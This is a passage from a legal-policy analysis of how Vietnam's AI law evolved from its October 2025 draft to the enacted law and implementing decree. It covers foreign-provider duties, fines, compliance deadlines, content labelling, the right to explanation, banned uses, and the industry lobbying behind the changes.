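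The draft that followed the Assembly's discussion of 21 November was easier on foreign companies in most respects. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reports that it dropped data localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers and reduced the duties on general-purpose models. The draft also introduced fines of up to 2% of global revenue.

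| Subject | October draft | November draft, according to MLex | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | Legal entity or agent | Contact point, plus a legal representative if certification is mandatory | Contact point, plus a commercial presence or authorised representative if certification is mandatory |
| Storing data in Vietnam | No express duty | Duty dropped | No express duty, but listed applications must run on national infrastructure |
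| Registration by foreign providers | Mandatory for high-risk systems | Dropped | Replaced by notification for medium- and high-risk systems |
| General-purpose models | Duties in Articles 20 to 22 | Fewer duties | No separate duties |
| Maximum fine | None stated | Up to 2% of global revenue | None stated |

The end of registration was a smaller concession than it sounds, because the new notification rule applies to foreign providers too.

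The enacted law went further than the November draft on general-purpose models. It mentions them only as technology that the state should develop and provide, and it does not define systemic risk, so Lexcomm's proposed test and grace period had nothing left to apply to. A company that offers its model to the public as a chatbot still has duties, because the chatbot is an AI system.

Domestic companies may have lost out, because Article 20 of the October draft would have guaranteed some of the cooperation that FPT Software wanted from model developers, though not for most open-source models. A Vietnamese company that builds on a foreign model now has to negotiate for that cooperation, probably with a much larger supplier.

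The law gives Lexcomm most of what it wanted on trade secrets. Inspectors can still obtain training data under Article 28, but the handover must comply with intellectual property law. Article 31 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential and to request only information that is necessary and proportionate. Articles 14 and 15 do not require providers of medium- or high-risk systems to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or parameters when explaining how their systems work.

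The enacted law omits the fine of 2% of global revenue, which would have mattered most to multinationals. A company with worldwide sales of $5 billion could have been fined $100 million, even if it sold very little in Vietnam. Article 29 provides for administrative penalties, criminal liability and compensation, and leaves the details of administrative penalties to the government. This is close to the October draft, which also referred to general laws and left the penalties for later. But the October draft was stricter about compensation. It required insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee for high-risk systems and allowed higher compensation than usual as a deterrent.

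### Less time to comply

The enacted law applies from 1 March 2026 and does not phase in duties for new systems. Article 35 gives existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 if they are used in health, education or finance. Baker McKenzie gives the deadlines as 1 March and 1 September 2027. Until then, these systems may keep running unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm.

FPT Software suggested the same figures but wanted the period to start when the criteria came out. The law starts it when the law takes effect, and much of that time had passed before the later rules came out. The list of high-risk systems was published only eight months before the first deadline, which applies to 39 of the list's 46 entries. Providers of high-risk systems also have much less time than under the October draft, which would have given existing systems until 2029.

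BSA asked for a gap between the publication of the rules and their entry into force. The law did not provide one, and Decree 142 took effect the day after the government issued it.

### Possible reasons for the changes

The lighter rules on local presence and data storage match what BSA wanted, and the ministry knew the association well. BSA (2026) says it commented on drafts of the Law on Digital Technology Industry in September 2024 and April 2025, and discussed AI governance with ministry officials in Hanoi in March 2025. It is therefore plausible that BSA had some influence, but its views could have reached the drafters well before the consultation, which makes it harder to credit the October submission in particular.

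The timing points at least as strongly to the Assembly. The new draft appeared within four days of the deputies' discussion and more than a month after the comment period closed. The deputies may have asked for the changes, or officials may have used the revision to make changes they had already prepared. The drafters may also have removed the general-purpose model rules partly because they were shortening the whole law. Trade talks may also have had an influence, but no ministry or Assembly document appears to connect them with these clauses.

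The 2% fine is a clearer case, because it was not in the October draft and the workshop papers could not have objected to it. The drafters added it in November and removed it before the vote on 10 December. Whoever persuaded them to remove it must have done so after the public consultation had ended.

### The dispute over the decree

The draft decree of 4 February 2026 reopened the question of local presence. Its Article 17.5 required a contact point in Vietnam for any provider of an AI system with a "foreign element", a term it did not explain. BSA pointed out in its comments of 12 February that the rule seemed to apply regardless of risk, although the law requires a contact point only for high-risk systems. BSA wanted the ministry to delete the rule, arguing that it would discourage investment and limit Vietnamese people's access to AI services.

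As a fallback, BSA proposed applying the requirement only to deployers of high-risk systems with substantial operations in Vietnam. BSA had a strong case against the wider rule, but this alternative would have left very little of the requirement, because the law puts the duty on the foreign provider, while the deployer is often a Vietnamese bank or hospital that the authorities can already reach.

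BSA also complained that the ministry had allowed only six days for comments, including a weekend. It asked for 12 to 18 months to comply after the final guidance, and for permission to notify the ministry of a system's risk class at or shortly after launch. For serious incidents in high-risk systems, it wanted at least 72 hours to report instead of 24. It also wanted only deployers to report, and no reports for medium-risk systems, because it said the law required them only for high-risk ones. However, Article 12 of the law covers serious incidents in any AI system and requires developers and providers to notify the authorities.

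The final decree met some of these requests. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it allows 72 hours for a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious incidents. Providers and deployers must report incidents whatever the system's risk class, and notification is still required before deployment. Providers need only disclose information they can lawfully access and control, and they may use equivalent international technical documents. The law firm's account does not mention a contact point for every foreign provider. According to the firm, the decree leaves unclear how the law's rule on a commercial presence or representative applies to AI services sold across borders, so the Singapore company would still need legal advice.

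On 20 May, three weeks after the decree came out, BSA and other industry associations wrote to the prime minister. According to BSA, they asked the government not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high- or medium-risk by default, to let companies use recognised standards to meet the high-risk requirements, and to make the labelling rules more flexible. A general-purpose assistant is hard to classify because the same product can write a poem or assess a loan application, and its provider may not know how a customer will use it.

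The June list of high-risk systems names particular uses, which largely settles the high-risk half of this request. The decree already relied on such a list before the letter. The medium-risk half is less certain. The decree may exempt office-support tools, but a public chatbot could still count as medium-risk.

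## Labelling, explanations and banned uses

Article 12 of the October draft required that users of a medium-risk public chatbot be able to tell that it is AI, although such a chatbot did not need a conformity assessment. The article also set rules on labelling AI-made content and gave people a right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems. Article 14 listed the uses that the draft banned outright. These provisions affect the public more directly than the rules on assessments or local offices, but most of the published comments on them came from businesses and their lawyers.

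### Article 12 of the October draft

Suppose an advertising agency in Hanoi uses a foreign company's video generator to make a commercial in which a famous singer seems to recommend a brand of coffee. The foreign company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Under the 10 October text of *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, users had to know when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious from context. Providers of medium- and high-risk systems had to build tools that let deployers give clear notice, and keep technical logs confirming the notice. In September, Deputy Minister Phương described a duty to notify users before they interact with AI, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam's AI law to require user notification before AI interactions*, but the October text did not specify when users had to be notified.

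The draft required a label on text, images, audio and video that AI had made or significantly edited, once someone published them widely. The label had to be clear to people and machine-readable. The marked-up 6 October copy of *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* shows that an earlier wording covered "deeply" edited content, so the new wording probably covered more.

A stricter rule applied to imitations of real people, objects, places or events that could mislead. The provider had to label them clearly as AI-made and make their origin traceable. If the provider and deployer failed to take reasonable technical measures and this harmed someone's rights, they were jointly liable, and that person could claim full compensation from either of them. The drafters added this liability between 6 and 10 October.

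Article 12 also let people affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for a reasonable explanation, which had to cover where the input data came from, how the system processed it and the basis for the result. Companies had to answer within a reasonable time, without revealing state secrets, trade secrets or personal data. The drafters presumably meant other people's personal data, since an explanation of a refused loan would be of little use without the applicant's own data.

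### Objections to the labelling rules

Lexcomm Vietnam noticed that the drafters had removed a sentence under which the government would specify the form of notices and labels, the technical standards and "reasonable exemptions". The sentence was in Article 10(3) of the September draft, and the 6 October revision still had a similar one in Article 11(5), so the drafters cut it over the following four days. Lexcomm Vietnam asked whether providers could now choose their own methods or had to wait for instructions. If instructions were coming, the firm wanted the government to consult specialists first and stay close to international standards. It warned that a duty unique to Vietnam would burden multinational providers and make the country less competitive in AI than the EU, South Korea or the United States.

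The firm also suggested following the EU in allowing invisible watermarks, which software can detect but people cannot see. It said the EU AI Act permits them for every system that needs a label, which is only partly right. Under Article 50, an invisible watermark can satisfy the provider's duty to mark output in a machine-readable form, but a deployer that publishes a deepfake (a realistic imitation of a real person, object, place or event) must also disclose that AI made it. An invisible watermark would help software trace the coffee commercial, but viewers would still think the singer had endorsed the brand.

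LuatVietnam's Trần wanted clearer rules on how much use of AI makes a label necessary. The phrase "significantly edited" leaves it unclear whether many ordinary cases need one, such as a machine translation that a person has corrected. Trần also proposed in slides that AI products cite their sources so that users can check the information. This is practical for an AI legal assistant, which can cite the statute it is summarising, but harder for a general-purpose model, which often answers from patterns in a huge amount of text and may have no single source.

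### Labels in the enacted law

Article 11 of the law that the National Assembly passed in December divides labelling duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people who interact with it directly know that it is AI. It must also put machine-readable marks on the audio, images and video the system generates.

The deployer must give clear notice when it publishes AI-made or AI-edited content that could mislead people about whether a person or event is real. It must also put an easily recognisable label on imitations of a real person's appearance or voice and on re-creations of real events. In films, art and other creative works, the label must not get in the way of showing or enjoying the work.

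The foreign company would therefore mark the video file, and the agency would label the commercial for viewers. This division matches VCCI's request for clear responsibilities at each stage from developer to deployer. The joint liability for misleading content is gone, so the singer would have to claim compensation under ordinary civil law.

The new rule on notice also partly resolves Trần's question. In the October draft, the duty to label edited content depended on how much AI had changed it, but it now depends on whether the result could mislead. An accurate AI translation of a press release would probably need no notice, while a small edit that falsely places a politician at a meeting would. The law does not require AI products to cite their sources.

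Some content covered by the October draft may no longer need a visible label, because Article 11 mentions people and events but not places or objects. For example, this law would probably not require a visible label on a hotel advertisement showing an AI-made picture of a beach the hotel does not have, although consumer law may forbid the deception. According to VietNamNet, the bill presented to the Assembly in November also applied its rules on AI-made content to media, advertising, propaganda and public information. The enacted law does not single out these fields.

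Article 11(6) restores a shorter version of the sentence whose absence Lexcomm had noted. It leaves the form of notices and labels to the government but does not mention reasonable exemptions. Instead, the duties to make a system recognisable and to give notice of misleading content apply unless the law provides otherwise. Invisible watermarks could probably serve as the provider's machine-readable marks, if the government's rules allow them, but not as the deployer's visible labels. Industry associations were still asking for more flexible labelling rules in May 2026.

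It is less clear whether the transparency duty covers low-risk systems. Article 11 applies the duty to any system that interacts directly with people, and no longer makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. But Articles 14 and 15 repeat it only for high- and medium-risk systems, so a provider could argue that a low-risk system is exempt.

### The right to an explanation

The 6 October revision included the right to an explanation as both a basic principle and a specific rule, but by 10 October only the rule remained. Lexcomm did not oppose it but pointed out that the draft gave no procedure for using it. People would not know whether to write to the company or go through the planned government portal for AI, and companies would not know how long they had to reply. The firm asked the drafters to settle this in the next draft or in a decree.

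The enacted law gives people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Article 14 requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to give users and affected people public information about what the system does, how it operates and what its risks are. A rejected loan applicant could read a general description of the bank's scoring system, but could not use this law to find out why the system rejected their application.

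The enacted law lets affected persons demand less than the October draft did, but it defines them more broadly. The draft covered individuals who suffered direct and significant effects. The law also covers organisations and indirect effects, including damage to reputation or lost access to services.

No public document appears to explain why the drafters removed the right. Companies might have welcomed its removal, since individual explanations cost money and can reveal how a model works. But the change does not match Lexcomm's request for a procedure, which would have made the right easier to use.

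Article 27 of the enacted law adds some protection for people who deal with public authorities. An official who relies on an AI system remains responsible for the decision. Agencies must prepare an impact assessment for any high-risk system, and for any other system that significantly affects human rights, social fairness or the public interest. They must publish the assessment, except for secrets and personal data. But the assessment covers the use of the system as a whole, so it would not explain a decision about one person.

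### Children and users

EuroCham asked for specific protection for children because they are "direct users and subjects of AI". The October draft already banned systems that exploited people's weaknesses on account of age, but the ban did not name children. Article 7 of the enacted law forbids exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, including children, to harm them or others. Article 6 requires AI used in education to suit learners' age and development, with precautions against risks in grading and sorting them.

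These provisions only partly meet the request. The ban applies only if someone exploits a child's vulnerability and causes harm, and the education rule does not cover games or companion chatbots that children use at home. The law sets no minimum age for using AI.

EuroCham also wanted duties for users, to make the public more aware of AI. Article 13 of the October draft already required users to report incidents and barred them from modifying systems without permission. The enacted law adds that users of medium-risk systems must follow the rules on notices and labels, and it forbids anyone to remove or falsify a required label. A viewer who cut the label out of the coffee commercial and reposted the edited version would break the law.

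It is less clear what people must do when they make deepfakes for fun, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use. Article 23 may do more for public awareness than any of these duties, since it puts basic AI and the ethics of technology into the compulsory school curriculum.

### Banned uses

The September draft's list of banned uses resembled the one in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert mentions bans on harmful manipulation, large biometric databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and education, and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public, which means identifying people at a distance as they pass, for example by matching their faces to a database. The law firm DFDL's *Vietnam: Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence Released for Public Consultation* also lists social credit scoring that leads to unfair discrimination,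 and says the exception to the police ban covers narrowly approved cases of serious crime. All five bans have counterparts in Article 5, and none reached the enacted law unchanged.

In the table, "unclear" marks bans that neither summary of the September draft mentions.

| Use | September draft | 6 October revision and October draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Ban | Ban | Narrower ban |
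| Social credit scoring with unfair results | Ban | Ban | No specific ban |
| Real-time biometric identification in public by police | Ban with exceptions | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Large face databases from untargeted collection | Ban | Ban if the collection is unlawful | No specific ban, but data laws apply |
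| Exploiting vulnerable groups | Unclear | Ban | Ban |
| Fake content that seriously endangers security or public order | Unclear | Ban | Ban |
| Systems used to oppose the state | Unclear | Ban | No specific ban, but other laws apply |

The bans on police biometrics and emotion recognition disappeared in the first week of the consultation. The clean copy of the 6 October revision, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, contains neither. The marked-up copy shows old and new wording side by side for other bans but omits these two, so the drafters had probably removed them in an earlier version. Neither copy gives a reason. The workshop papers and BSA's submission came later, so they cannot explain the change. The drafters may have thought the ban on police biometrics unnecessary, because the draft already exempted systems used only for security, or the police may have objected to it.

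An employer can probably use emotion recognition on office staff without meeting any of the high-risk duties, because the prime minister's list does not cover employment. Data protection law still applies.

The remaining bans became stricter between 6 and 10 October. The earlier draft covered only commercial uses and uses with large-scale effects, and it allowed research on banned systems in controlled settings. The later draft banned selling or using these systems "in any form" and dropped the research clause, although the general exemption for scientific research in Article 1 remained. It also removed the prime minister's power to add to the list, which made the bans more predictable for companies.

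Lexcomm's main complaint was that the bans were vague. The draft prohibited deliberate manipulation that takes away people's autonomy and leads to physical or mental harm, without defining loss of autonomy or the kind and degree of harm. The firm feared that the vagueness would discourage new products. It also pointed out that existing Vietnamese rules did not define social credit scoring. A lender that used applicants' social media activity to set interest rates could not have been sure whether the ban applied.

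Lexcomm also wanted the draft's rule on fake content to make clear that it banned people and organisations from using AI to create or spread dangerous material. Article 14 listed banned systems, so a provider might have worried that an ordinary image generator was illegal because someone could misuse it.

The enacted law largely meets this request, because Article 7 prohibits developing, supplying or using AI for particular purposes. LuatVietnam's *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026* sorts the prohibitions into six groups, most of which concern conduct rather than types of system. The drafters made this change late, as the bill still had a separate class of unacceptable risk when the minister presented it to the Assembly, according to VietNamNet.

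The law deals with Lexcomm's other complaints mostly by deleting the disputed wording, including the references to loss of autonomy and social credit scoring. The manipulation ban now applies only when someone uses fake or simulated people or events, makes a deliberate and systematic effort to deceive or manipulate, and seriously harms people's rights. The law still doesn't define "serious harm". A chatbot that pressured lonely users into spending their savings might escape this ban if it did not imitate a real person or event, although the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups could apply. The Hanoi Times reported similar wording about fake or simulated people and events in the bill that went to the Standing Committee on 17 November, so that part of the change came before the deputies' debate.

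The October draft also banned developing or using AI systems to oppose the Vietnamese state. It did not define opposition, so Lexcomm's complaint about vague terms applied at least as strongly to this ban. Lexcomm commented on four of the six listed bans but not this one, and the published comments of LuatVietnam and EuroCham do not mention it either. Companies had little to gain from raising such a sensitive subject. The enacted law drops the separate ban but forbids using AI for anything that other laws prohibit. Vietnam's criminal code already punishes making or spreading material against the state, so the deletion probably changes little in practice.

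### Comments from civil society and academics

No human rights group, children's organisation or consumer association appears to have published comments on the draft, though some may have written to the ministry privately. Academics spoke publicly, but published accounts of their comments include little about these provisions beyond Hồ Tú Bảo's request for a definition of AI ethics. The closest thing to a rights group's submission was EuroCham's request about children, which the business chamber listed under "Human Rights".

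Companies had good reason to comment on labels, which they would have to design, and on vague bans, which they might break by accident, but much less reason to defend limits on police cameras or a customer's right to question a refusal. The lack of published objections is therefore weak evidence that the public accepted the loss of these protections. The draft also changed so quickly that the losses were easy to miss. Anyone who read only the September version could have believed until the consultation closed that both dropped bans were still in the text.
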